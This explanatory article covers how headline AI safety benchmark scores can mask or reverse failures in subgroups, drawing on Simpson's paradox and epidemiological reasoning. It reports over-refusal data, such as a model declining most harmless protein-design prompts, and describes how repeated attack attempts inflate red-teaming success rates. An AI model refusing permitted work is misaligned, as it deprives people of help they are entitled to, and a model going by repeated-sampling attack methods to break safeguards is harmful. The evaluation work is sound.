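# How aggregate AI safety scores can hide or reverse failures in subgroups

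## What a headline safety score averages over

An AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts and a rule for grading the replies. Developers and outside researchers give the prompts to a language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and grade its replies. They usually publish a single number, the headline score, such as the share of dangerous requests the model refused or the share of questions it answered truthfully. Companies report this score when they release a model, and customers use it to choose between models.

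The headline score is an average over test cases that can differ a lot in language, topic, the people they mention, and the software around the model. Cases that share such a feature form a subgroup. A model can fail badly in one subgroup with little effect on the average, and one model can even beat another on the average while losing to it in every subgroup. Epidemiologists have long dealt with both effects, because the patients of two hospitals or the residents of two towns seldom have the same mix of ages, and many of the remedies come from their field.

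### From prompts to a rate

Evaluators write or collect prompts, and the model answers each one, often several times because its replies vary. A judge, which may be a person or another model, labels each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. The safety score is the share of answers with a given label.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) did this on a small scale, using 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Three of the authors read the answers and sorted them into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the harmless questions (6.4%) and partly refused another 2%. The team also tried a script that counted any answer opening with "I'm sorry" or a similar phrase as a refusal. On the same answers, it gave a refusal rate of 13.2%. For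 example, it wrongly counted a reply about a dead hamster as a refusal because GPT-4 had begun with condolences.

Larger tests commonly use language models as judges. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of three models to label most of its 13,389 answers by majority vote. One of the three came from NVIDIA, so a separate pair of judges labelled the answers of the NVIDIA model under test to ensure that no judge graded a model from its own company. The choice of judge can affect a score as much as the choice of model. In a pilot for *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), replacing one judge with another raised the measured rate of unsafe answers from Google's Gemini from 6.4% to 17.4%, although the answers had not changed. The same two judges agreed on 97.9% of the answers when they only had to decide whether Gemini had refused, which suggests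 that refusal is much easier to label than harm.

### Refusals, harmful answers and false ones

Safety rates come in three families, which count refusals, harmful answers and false answers.

A refusal rate means little unless readers know which requests the model refused. Developers want a model to refuse to explain how to poison a neighbour, but not how to kill a Python process. Röttger and colleagues observe that a model that refused everything would be harmless but useless. Safety evaluations therefore need two rates: the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model declines, and the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that it answers unsafely.

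Weidener and colleagues give a recent case. Their 141 prompts on protein design come in sets of three that pose the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6% of all prompts, the highest figure among 19 models, but it also refused 91.5% of the harmless ones. Grok 4.20, from xAI, came only seventh with 46.3%. It refused 3.0% of the harmless prompts and 81.7% of the riskiest, a wider gap than any other model managed. (Even the riskiest prompts in the main test keep a legitimate research purpose, so refusing them is not plainly right either.)

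The standard large test of over-refusal is *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), which used a model to rewrite toxic requests into 80,000 harmless ones, with about 1,000 especially hard cases and 600 toxic prompts as a check. Across 32 models, *OR-Bench* found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones, so a model that is better at refusing toxic prompts is often worse at answering harmless ones. Anthropic reported such a trade-off in June 2026. On cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but it also refused harmless requests more often. A single refusal rate would have shown only that refusals increased. In July, Anthropic again reported separate results for Claude Opus 5, one for harmless responses to harmful requests and one for over-refusal.

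Harmfulness rates cover dangerous instructions as well as insults and stereotypes. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, which consists of 315 harmful prompts, each in English and nine other languages, for 3,150 in all. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) contains 274,186 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups, half of them toxic and half benign, and was built for programs that detect hate speech rather than for chatbots. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) contains 58,492 multiple-choice questions that test for stereotypes on nine social dimensions, such as age and religion, and on two combinations of dimensions. Half of the BBQ questions give too little information to answer, so "unknown" is correct, and half give enough. As *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) explains, the original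 scoring yields four numbers: an accuracy score and a bias score for each half.

The usual benchmark for honesty is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which has 817 questions, across 38 categories, that some people would answer with a popular misconception. It counts "No comment" as truthful, so a model that gave no other reply would score 100%. For this reason, it also measures whether answers are informative. The best model at the time, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on 21%. Another benchmark named *RefusalBench* (2025) separately counts wrongful refusals on questions that the supplied material can answer and wrongful answers on questions that it cannot.

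### The weighted average

Suppose that a benchmark has n prompts in K subgroups, with n₁ prompts in the first, n₂ in the second and so on, and that the model's failure rates in them are p₁, p₂ and so on. The number of failures in subgroup k is nₖpₖ. Adding these up and dividing by n gives the headline failure rate:

H = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K, where wₖ = nₖ/n.

The weights w add up to 1 and represent the prompt mix. In a plain average, each weight is the share of benchmark prompts of that kind, which may have little to do with how often users ask such things or how much harm a failure does.

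The weights in an average can be accidental, as they are in BBQ. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-role Debates as Feedback for Bias Mitigation in LLMs* (2024) lists 15,960 BBQ questions on race combined with gender (27.3% of the total) and 864 on sexual orientation (1.5%). Nobody chose to give the first category eighteen times the weight of the second. Parrish and colleagues wrote at least 25 templates for every category, but each template generates between 8 and 200 questions, depending partly on how many group names fit its blanks. If a model went from answering every sexual orientation question correctly to answering every one wrong, its plain average over all of BBQ would fall by only 1.5 percentage points.

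Suites that combine several benchmarks add another set of weights. Stanford's HELM Safety takes the mean of five benchmarks, so each counts for one fifth, however many prompts it has. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined the four that contain harmful requests. On three of them, models passed between 92% and 94% of items on average. Models still differed enough for analysis only on HarmBench, where the average was 67%. If two models differ by 20 points on HarmBench and tie on the other four benchmarks, their overall scores differ by 4 points.

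The arithmetic of masking is just as simple. Let 95% of prompts belong to a subgroup in which the model fails 1% of the time and 5% to one in which it fails 30% of the time. Then

H = 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 0.95% + 1.5% = 2.45%.

Suppose a model fails on 19 of 1,900 prompts in one subgroup (1%) and 30 of 100 in another (30%), for an overall failure rate of 2.45%. A reader who sees only the overall rate cannot tell this model from one that fails at 2.45% in both subgroups, or from one that never fails in the large subgroup and fails 49% of the time in the small one. An update that changed the subgroup failure rates from 1% and 30% to 0% and 49% would leave the headline score unchanged.

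GPT-4's result on XSTest is similar. Its overall full-refusal rate of 6.4% is an average over ten types of question, with 25 prompts each. GPT-4 fully refused no prompts in seven of the types, but it refused 13 of the 25 (52%) about the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. With so few prompts, the true rate for that type could be anywhere from about a third to 70%, but it is very unlikely to be near 6.4%. The overall rate clearly masks this failure, though the failure probably does little harm because, as Röttger and colleagues note, real users seldom ask such questions.

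In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, responded much like earlier models to prompts on usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. It also reported regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, which it had largely dealt with by changing the instructions in its own chat product. The general description would have hidden this decline on one of the most serious topics tested if Anthropic had not reported the topic separately.

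One way to avoid the problem is not to average across topics. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) set each system's overall grade by its worst hazard category. Its reference model gave unsafe answers to 1.2% of prompts overall, ranging from 0.3% on indiscriminate weapons to 3.0% on sex-related crime. Grading by the worst category helps only with the divisions the designers thought of. Each category rate was still an average over typical, malicious and vulnerable users, and many systems' results differed strongly between these user types.

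### Counting every failure as one

The formula also adds the same amount, 1/n, for each failure, whether the answer was a tasteless joke or a usable recipe for a poison. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) use pass/fail proportions as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguish degrees of harm, and just 14 of those justify their grades by earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The rest rely on the designers' judgment or on labels from a language model, or give no reason. The team coded the benchmarks by hand and regards the counts as indicative, but coding errors could not explain so large a majority. Benchmarks also usually omit confidence intervals, which would show how far a rate might be off by chance.

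Yu and colleagues show how the expected liability from a small failure rate depends on the severity of the failures. They multiply GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% failure rate on requests for copyrighted text by rough estimates of how common such requests are, how often a violation leads to a legal claim, how many queries a medium-sized platform handles in a year, and what a court would award. At average damages of about $31,600, the expected liability is on the order of $10,000 a year. At $2.9 million, near the top of their range, it is about ninety times as much, although the benchmark failure rate is 0.6% in both cases. The inputs are guesses to within a factor of ten or so, which is accurate enough to show that the same rate can carry very different liability.

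Severity-weighted scoring is also rare in tests of AI agents, systems that act through software tools instead of only writing replies. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists this as one of the field's limitations. One exception to pass/fail grading is Stanford AIMS's *AIR-Bench 2024* data, which cover 7,723 prompts and 66 models and preserve intermediate grades between 0 and 1.

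### Four problems with averages

Masking is easy to confuse with three other problems that need different fixes. It can affect a single model's score, even when no models are being compared. Giving every model the same test does not remove it, and the only fix is to look at the subgroup rates.

Reversal, better known as Simpson's paradox, occurs when one model has a lower failure rate than another in every subgroup but a higher failure rate overall. This cannot happen if each subgroup has the same weight in both models' scores, because the gap between the headline scores is then a weighted average of the subgroup gaps, which all favor the same model.

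Unequal prompt mixes can mislead even without a reversal. Suppose two models both fail on 1% of easy prompts and 30% of hard ones. If hard prompts make up 5% of the first model's test and 20% of the second's, the headline failure rates are 2.45% and 6.8%. The second model looks almost three times as bad, although both fail at the same rate on each type of prompt. Testing both on the same mix removes the difference, but someone has to choose the mix. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), which tests models on conflicting evidence, reports that its conclusion depended on whether it used a plain mean or one that balanced the categories. But under the balanced mean, a model with no usable answers could still score 0.400 by correctly choosing when to refuse.

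The remaining problem is the measure used to compare models. When two models are tested on the same mix of prompts, the overall difference or ratio of their failure rates stays within the range of the subgroup values. But the odds ratio, which compares p/(1 − p) for the two models, where p is the failure rate, can be closer to 1 overall than in any subgroup, even when nothing distorts the comparison.

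## How a combined failure rate can reverse every subgroup comparison

A reversal can occur only if some prompts are harder than others and the models are tested on different proportions of hard ones. Statisticians worked out the arithmetic more than a century ago in studies of heredity and medicine, and the same arithmetic applies to model tests.

### From Yule to Simpson

In *Notes on the Theory of Association of Attributes in Statistics* (1903), the statistician Udny Yule imagined a trait that half of all fathers and sons have, but only a tenth of mothers and daughters. Fathers with the trait are no more likely than other fathers to have sons with it, and the same is true of mothers and daughters. But when equal numbers of father–son and mother–daughter pairs are combined, 43% of the children whose recorded parent has the trait also have it, compared with 30% of all the children. The trait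 looks heritable only because most of the parents who have it are fathers, whose recorded children are all sons, and sons have the trait more often than daughters.

Yule also derived the size of this false association. Take N records, n of which belong to a subgroup C, and suppose that attributes A and B are unrelated both inside C and outside it. Write e(A, B) for the number of records with both attributes minus the number expected if the two were unrelated in the pooled data. Then

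e(A, B) = N × e(A, C) × e(B, C) / [n × (N − n)].

In a safety test, A could stand for "the answer came from this model", B for "the answer failed" and C for "the prompt was adversarial" (written to provoke a failure). The false association vanishes if adversarial prompts are no harder than others, which is unlikely. It also vanishes if both models get the same share of adversarial prompts, which an evaluator can arrange. Yule similarly advised doctors testing a new antitoxin to give it to the same proportion of men and women.

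His textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, describes a hospital that ignores this advice. The hospital has 100 male patients, of whom 30% die, and 100 female patients, of whom 60% die, and it tries a new treatment on 80 of the men and 40 of the women. Even if the treatment does nothing, it looks effective in the pooled figures, because 48 of the 120 treated patients die (40%), compared with 42 of the 80 untreated patients (52.5%).

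In 1951, Edward Simpson published a case in which pooling hides an effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) reproduces his figures for 52 patients. Half recover with the treatment (20 of 40) and half without it (6 of 12). But among men, 62% recover with the treatment and 57% without it, and among women, 44% recover with it and 40% without it. The treatment appears useless in the combined figures because most of the treated patients are women, who recover less often.

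The name "Simpson's paradox" comes from Colin Blyth, whose *On Simpson's Paradox and the Sure-Thing Principle* (1972) deals with full reversals. A well-known study of kidney stones contains one. Open surgery succeeded on 93% of small stones and 73% of large ones, while a less invasive treatment succeeded on 87% and 69%. Over all stones, however, open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and the less invasive treatment in 83%, because doctors had used open surgery for most of the large stones. *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither* points out that success rates differed by 16 points between small and large stones, but the overall rates for the two treatments differed by only 5. To produce that misleading gap, stone size had to affect success rates by at least as much as the gap itself.

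### A worked example with two models

Suppose that model A fails on 1% of plain prompts and 20% of adversarial ones, while model B fails on 2% and 25%, respectively. A is safer on both types. Evaluators test A on 200 plain and 800 adversarial prompts, and B on 800 plain and 200 adversarial ones.

| | Plain prompts | Adversarial prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 of 200 (1%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 162 of 1,000 (16.2%) |
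| Model B | 16 of 800 (2%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 66 of 1,000 (6.6%) |

On the combined rates, B looks more than twice as safe. A significance test would make this wrong conclusion look more certain. With 1,000 prompts per model, the 95% confidence interval for the combined gap runs from about 7 to 12 points, while the true gaps of 1 and 5 points within the subgroups are small enough to be mistaken for chance. Adding prompts in the same proportions would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

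The reversal can also happen with less lopsided mixes of prompts. If 20% of B's prompts are adversarial, A's combined failure rate is higher than B's when more than 29.5% of A's prompts are adversarial.

Changing the subgroup sizes cannot reverse the order of two models if one fails less often in its worst subgroup than the other does in its best. In every other case, some choice of sizes for each model will reverse it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Malinas's *Simpson's Paradox* (2001) gives limits which imply that a model can fail at least twice as often as another in every subgroup and still have a combined failure rate near zero when the other's is near 50%. For instance, suppose one model fails on every adversarial prompt and 0.2% of plain ones, and the other fails half as often on each type. If the first gets almost only plain prompts and the second almost only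 adversarial ones, their combined rates approach 0.2% and 50%.

Simulations by Pavlides and Perlman, which the encyclopedia cites, found reversals in fewer than 3% of randomly generated tables. Accidental reversals may therefore be rare, but evaluators do not choose prompts the way the simulations drew tables. They may deliberately give the hardest prompts to the model they trust most. They can also divide the results in many ways, and each division is another chance to find a reversal.

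A customer choosing between A and B should choose A, which is safer on both plain and adversarial prompts, as long as the choice does not change which prompts arrive. This follows from the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which holds that someone who would prefer an option whether or not a certain event happened should prefer it without knowing if the event will happen. Blyth constructed an exception involving sequential operations. The principle could also fail for the customer if, say, A had a reputation that attracted many more people trying to break it.

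### Why shared test items rule out a reversal

Let aₖ and bₖ be the failure rates of A and B in subgroup k. If both models answer the same items and each item counts equally for both, then subgroup k has the same weight wₖ in both headline rates, and

H_A − H_B = Σ wₖaₖ − Σ wₖbₖ = Σ wₖ(aₖ − bₖ).

If A fails less often in every subgroup, every term is negative, so the sum is negative too. In the worked example, the subgroup differences are −1 and −5 points, so A's combined failure rate is between 1 and 5 points lower on any shared mix.

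If B's test has different weights vₖ, the formula gains a term:

H_A − H_B = Σ wₖ(aₖ − bₖ) + Σ (wₖ − vₖ)bₖ.

The added term depends on B's failure rates and the two mixes, but not on A's failure rates. In the example, the original sum is −4.2 points, which is A's real advantage over B on A's mix. The added term is +13.8 points because A's test was harder. Together they give the misleading gap of 9.6 points.

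Matching proportions rules out a reversal only for the subgroups the evaluator matched. Two tests with equal shares of adversarial prompts can still differ in their mix of languages or topics, and the combined rate can then reverse the comparisons within those languages or topics. Using the same items in both tests rules out a reversal for every way of dividing the items, including ways nobody has considered.

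When the tests differ, an analyst can still compute both averages with one set of weights, a method called standardisation. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, do this for the six largest departments at Berkeley in 1973, which admitted 45% of male and 30% of female applicants. With the same department weights for both sexes, the rates become 39% for men and 43% for women. (Two of the six admitted men at a slightly higher rate, so this was not a complete reversal.)

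Some developers compare models on the same prompts. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, tests a Korean language model and others on 224 adversarial prompts in Korean, with GPT-5 judging all the answers. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, A.X K2 gave unsafe answers to 12.1% of the prompts and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 to 21.9%. Because both models answered the same prompts, A.X K2 must have done better in at least one of the five harm domains, but it could still have done worse in the other four.

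### How comparisons lose their shared items

Many published comparisons do not meet this condition. In its system card for GPT-5 (the report that accompanies a new model), OpenAI announced that it would soon stop publishing results on an older prompt set, which had become too easy to show progress, and use a harder one with longer conversations. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI merged its "hate" and "harassment" tests into one. Anyone who compares a new model's score with an old model's score from an earlier card may therefore be comparing results from two different tests. The comparison within the GPT-5.5 Instant card is sounder because OpenAI checks the new model against its predecessor with a paired McNemar test. This test uses only the prompts where the two models' results differ, so both models must have answered the same prompts.

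Red teaming, in which testers try to provoke unsafe answers, often breaks the condition by design, because human testers read each reply before deciding what to write next. If a model gives an unsafe answer right away, they record a success and move on. If it resists, they keep trying with harder prompts, so the more resistant model faces a harder test. The failure rate per prompt therefore depends partly on how persistent the testers were, and two models with the same rate may have faced prompts of very different difficulty.

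Live traffic has no fixed set of test requests. A model in a homework app gets different requests from one in a general chatbot, and an operator's own precautions can widen the difference. If a company sends suspicious requests to its most careful model, that model gets the hard cases, as the better treatment did in the kidney-stone study, and its failure rate may rise above that of a less careful model that gets only easy ones.

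Two models given the same prompts can still have failure rates that cover different prompts. This can happen when evaluators exclude answers that were cut off, that the judge could not label, or in which the model abstained. A model that abstains on the hardest questions is then scored on an easier set than one that attempts them all.

### When subgroups disagree, the weights choose the winner

The proof rules out reversal only when one model is better in every subgroup. When each model is better somewhere, the shared weights decide which one comes out ahead. Suppose that model A fails on 2% of English prompts and 20% of Zulu ones, and model B on 4% and 8%. If q is the share of Zulu prompts, the headline rates in percent are

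H_A = 2 + 18q and H_B = 4 + 4q.

When 10% of prompts are in Zulu, A has the lower combined failure rate, 3.8% compared with 4.4% for B. When 50% are in Zulu, B has the lower rate, 6% compared with 11% for A. If A's failure rate is d₁ points lower in one subgroup and B's is d₂ points lower in the other, the combined rates are equal when the second subgroup makes up d₁/(d₁ + d₂) of the prompts. Here that share is 2/(2 + 12), or about 14.3%. It would be smaller if B had a larger lead on Zulu prompts. The test results don't show whether 10% or 50% is the right share to use.

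Developers may also choose prompts that favour one model. OpenAI built its safety tests for the GPT-Live voice models around cases that the older voice models had not yet handled ideally. It states that the tests are deliberately hard and do not reflect failure rates in real use. OpenAI runs both generations of models on the same tests, so there can be no Simpson reversal. But the tests give extra weight to the older models' weak spots, so they could show an improvement even if a new model failed at least as often overall, but in different places.

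How often a change of weights would change a ranking varies with how different the subgroups are. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared open-weight models on test questions sorted by subject, and 29.5% of model pairs changed places between science and "art and sports". The typical model's best and worst ranks across subjects were five places apart.

*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) cut benchmarks down to the half of their questions that least favoured particular model families. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of comparisons between families reversed. Dropping half the questions is a milder change than going from science to sports, because the remaining questions probably cover most of the original range.

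Both of those studies measure ability more than safety. *CompanionBench* (2026), which tests emotional companionship, is closer to safety. It found that the rankings of 28 systems barely changed across 16 types of scenario, and that the harder scenarios were harder for nearly all the systems. High correlations between rankings can still hide swaps between adjacent systems, which are often the ones a buyer is choosing between.

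Yu and colleagues weighted failure rates on the AIR-Bench data by how common each type of harm is in practice. This changed which harms looked most serious, but not the ranking of the models. Weighting could hardly change the ranking within a single category, because it multiplies every model's rate by the same number. Across categories, the models that refused more tended to do so in every category, so the weights had little effect on the overall ranking. The choice of weights matters most when the leading models have similar scores but different weak spots.

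### When two success rates measure different things

Even when two rates use the same prompts and weights, comparing them is not valid if they measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about attack success rates, the share of harmful requests for which red teamers obtain a response that the judge counts as a success. Researchers use these rates to decide which model is safer and which attack method is more effective.

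The Microsoft team treats each published rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, which requests an attacker would make, how the results of several attempts are combined, and the conditions of the attack, such as whether the attacker prepared it on the model under test or on another one. A comparison is meaningful only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, which the team calls conceptual coherence, and the published rates estimate them accurately, which it calls measurement validity.

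Suppose that 65% of patients survive for two years on a new treatment and 40% survive for three years on the standard one. These rates lack coherence because they cover different periods, so we can learn little from comparing them about which treatment is better, and enrolling more patients would not help.

Chouldechova and colleagues found the same mistake in a widely cited study that reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an established one. For the new attack, the researchers had collected 392 answers to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising for the judge. For the older attack, they had judged a single answer. If a request has a success probability of p on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

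1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 1% and K = 392, this is 98%, so an attack that fails 99% of the time can look almost certain to work. The gap between 89% and 31% therefore cannot show which attack is better.

The team also sent 160 unaltered requests to Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study reported a baseline of 31% for these requests with one attempt each, and 88% for the best of 17 attack methods with about 50 attempts each. The studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but much of the best attack's apparent power may come from repetition.

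Repeated attempts can also reverse the ranking of two models. For example, one model might always fail on 20% of prompts and never on the rest, while another has a 5% chance of failing on each attempt at any prompt. With one attempt per prompt, their failure rates are 20% and 5%. With 49 attempts, the first model still fails at least once on 20% of prompts, but the second does so on 92%. Both rankings are valid, because a single attempt is closer to what an ordinary user experiences and many attempts are closer to what a determined attacker can achieve.

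*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) measured how often models gave unsafe answers to 5,694 AIR-Bench prompts. For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, 7.50% of answers were unsafe in a run with five answers per prompt, and 7.54% were unsafe in a separate run with 150. But the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 (14%) to 1,554 (27%). For Google's Gemma 3n E4B, the share of unsafe answers was 0.63% in both runs, while the number of affected prompts rose from 84 to 290. A report that gave only the share of unsafe answers would not show how many prompts can produce one.

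A comparison can be invalid even when both sides get the same number of attempts. The 160 requests were supposed to break the usage policies of major AI companies, but they include a question about how the subscription model of adult websites works. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests on political activities against OpenAI's policy and judged that answering would clearly break it in one case, be borderline in seven, and clearly be allowed in two. The earlier study reported that this category had its highest success rate against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, over 80%. A high failure rate in one subgroup can thus mean that its prompts are harmless. Judges that make different errors on different models can distort the comparison further.

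The team objects to comparing rates without saying what they estimate, but not to red teaming that simply looks for examples of unsafe behaviour, since one example is enough to show that a failure is possible. In the papers it reviewed, definitions of the success rate were frequently ambiguous, and the published code often left out the calculation. Without detailed records of individual attempts, researchers often cannot correct the comparison afterwards.

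## Deciding which subgroups to separate

In the worked example of plain and adversarial prompts, model A was safer than model B on both types, and a customer should have trusted the separate rates over the combined one. Sometimes, though, the combined rate is the right one, and an evaluator cannot tell which case applies from the numbers in the table alone.

### Two stories for one table

Simpson made this point in 1951 with two stories about the same 52 cases. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013), discusses both. In one, the cases are the patients described earlier, whose treatment helps both men and women when the sexes are counted separately but looks useless when they are combined. Simpson trusted the separate figures because a treatment that benefits both sexes "can hardly be rejected as valueless to the race".

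In the other, the cases are a pack of cards that a baby has played with. Half of the 12 court cards (kings, queens and jacks) are red, and so are half of the 40 plain ones. The baby preferred red cards and court cards, and was more likely to dirty them. If someone splits the pack into dirty and clean cards, a higher share of plain cards than court cards is red in both piles, by 62% to 57% among the dirty ones and 44% to 40% among the clean. These percentages are the same as those for the patients. But here the combined table gives the sensible answer, since a card's colour has nothing to do with whether it is a court card.

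Suppose the table for models A and B had the same numbers, but its columns showed short and long answers instead of plain and adversarial prompts. Suppose also that both models answered the same 1,000 prompts. A still fails less often in each column, but it wrote 800 long answers and B wrote only 200. Overall, A gives unsafe answers to 16.2% of the prompts and B to 6.6%. B is now the safer choice, because A's tendency to write long answers is part of what makes it unsafe.

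In 1981, Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick showed that an analyst cannot choose between the combined table and the subgroup tables by any statistical criterion. Pearl argues that the choice depends on what causes what. A patient's sex is not a result of the treatment, but in Lindley and Novick's plant example, the variable that defined the subgroups was a result of the factor under study. In *The Simpson's paradox unraveled* (2011), Hernán, Clayton and Keiding work out the causal structure of Simpson's two stories. In one, sex affects both who gets the treatment and who recovers. In the other, a playing card's colour and face both affect whether it gets dirty.

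### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Pearl draws these structures as diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. When an evaluator compares two models, the cause is which model answers, and the outcome is whether the answer is unsafe. Causal paths follow the arrows from the model to the outcome, while spurious paths begin with an arrow pointing into the choice of model. Under Pearl's back-door criterion, the evaluator should split by a feature if it blocks every spurious path and is not an effect of the model. Two people can check this rule by simulation. One builds an artificial process that produces a reversal, the other guesses from the diagram alone which table is right, and a simulated randomised trial then shows whether the guess was correct.

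A **confounder** affects both the outcome and which model answers. Suppose an operator sends most Zulu requests to model A, and both models fail more often in Zulu. The combined failure rates then make A look worse than it is, because it answers more of the difficult requests. Comparing the models within each language removes this distortion. If both models answer the same prompts, language doesn't affect which model answers, so it isn't a confounder. Splitting the results by language or topic may still reveal differences between subgroups, and its only drawback is smaller samples.

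A **mediator** lies on a causal path from the model to the outcome. Answer length is an example, because a longer answer has more room for a dangerous detail. Splitting by length removes any difference between two models that comes from how much they write. In a medical example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, birth control pills promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood, but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself causes clots. A comparison restricted to women who were not pregnant would leave out that benefit.

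Evaluators sometimes separate subgroups by a mediator, a variable through which a cause affects an outcome, because they want to exclude that path from the comparison. In the Berkeley admissions data, an applicant's sex may influence which department he or she applies to, so department is a mediator. Investigators compared men and women within departments because they wanted to know whether departments treated them differently. An operator who plans to cap every answer at 100 words has a similar reason to compare models on answers of equal length.

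Benchmarks of general helpfulness already try to adjust for answer length. AlpacaEval gives models 805 instructions, and a judge model compares each answer with a baseline model's. Such judges tend to favour long answers, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimates what the result would be if every model's answers were as long as the baseline's. The estimate depends on seeing both long and short answers from each model, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check for this. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's adjusted score between 23% and 29% by requesting different lengths. Length may also deserve some credit, as *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) treats the amount of information in an answer as a part of its quality that depends on length.

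Setting the length directly avoids some of these problems. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) compared seven models' unrestricted answers to 115 problems with their answers when told to use fewer than 50 words on mathematics and 10 on reading comprehension. An instruction to be brief may still change how a model reasons as well as how much it writes.

A **collider** is a common effect of two variables, and splitting the data by it can create a link between them. Two coin tosses are independent, but if we know that at least one came up tails, then heads on the first means the second was tails. Refusal is a collider in safety tests because it depends on both the model and how openly dangerous the prompt is.

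Suppose that 800 of 1,000 harmful prompts are openly dangerous and 200 are disguised. Model A refuses all 800 open prompts and answers the 200 disguised ones, 100 of them unsafely. Model B answers every prompt, usually harmlessly, but gives unsafe answers to 160 of the open prompts and 120 of the disguised ones. A's harmful compliance rate is 10% and B's is 28%. If an evaluator drops the refusals, A's rate rises to 50% (100 of 200 answers) and B's stays at 28%. A then looks worse because all its remaining prompts are disguised, although it did better than B on both types. Refusal is also a mediator here, since refusing is how A avoids much of the harm. Bias scores that omit refusals run the same risk.

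### The low-birth-weight paradox

Epidemiologists have found a similar problem in studies of smoking in pregnancy. Mothers who smoke are more likely to have underweight babies, and underweight babies die more often. Yet among underweight babies, those whose mothers smoke die less often than those whose mothers do not. Anyone who relied on the figures separated by birth weight might wrongly conclude that smoking protects small babies.

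*The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* quotes the usual explanation, from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. If the mother smoked, smoking is the likely reason for the baby's low weight. If she did not, the baby must be small for some other reason, perhaps malnutrition or a birth defect, which may be much more dangerous. The comparison is therefore between the babies of smokers and an unusually sick group of other babies. Similarly, the prompts Model A answered were unusually hard.

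This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, because the other causes often go unmeasured. In *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?*, Loh and Ananth (2025) examined a related puzzle in 203,990 US births. They separated the effect of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, into a part that runs through preterm birth and a part that does not. The second part appeared to cut deaths around birth by 40%. This apparent protection persisted after they adjusted for three other complications, including infection and poor growth. An unmeasured factor could still explain it, but only if it strongly affected mortality.

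Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024) warn in *Collider stratification bias II* that an association created by splitting on a collider does not reflect a causal relationship in any population, including the one the data came from.

Checking that a feature existed before the model answered rules out many such errors, including splits by answer length or refusal, but Pearl shows that this check doesn't catch them all. Suppose a medical app uses model A and a shopping app uses model B. In each app, 10% of requests are malicious, and both models fail on 20% of malicious requests and 1% of the rest, or 2.9% overall. A filter flags every request from the medical app but only the malicious ones from the shopping app. Among flagged requests, A fails on 2.9% and B on 20%, although the models are equally safe. The comparison is misleading even though the filter ran before either model answered, because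 the flag depends on both the app and whether the request is malicious.

Categories can also shift over time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, average scores on the verbal SAT, a US college admission test, fell by 7 to 12 points in every band of school grades between 1992 and 2002, while the average for all students rose. Schools had become more generous with grades, so the best students in each band moved into the band above. A developer could create a similar illusion by changing the filter that sorts prompts into plain and adversarial. If the new filter moved the hardest plain prompts into the adversarial category, where they were easier than average, the failure rate would fall in both categories even though the model hadn't changed.

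Splitting the data by more features does not necessarily bring an analyst closer to the truth. Pearl describes hypothetical students among whom smokers get higher grades overall, lower grades at every age, and higher grades again within every combination of age and parental income. He also constructs a diagram in which the correct answer alternates between the combined and separated data as the analyst adds variables one at a time.

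### Why equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness

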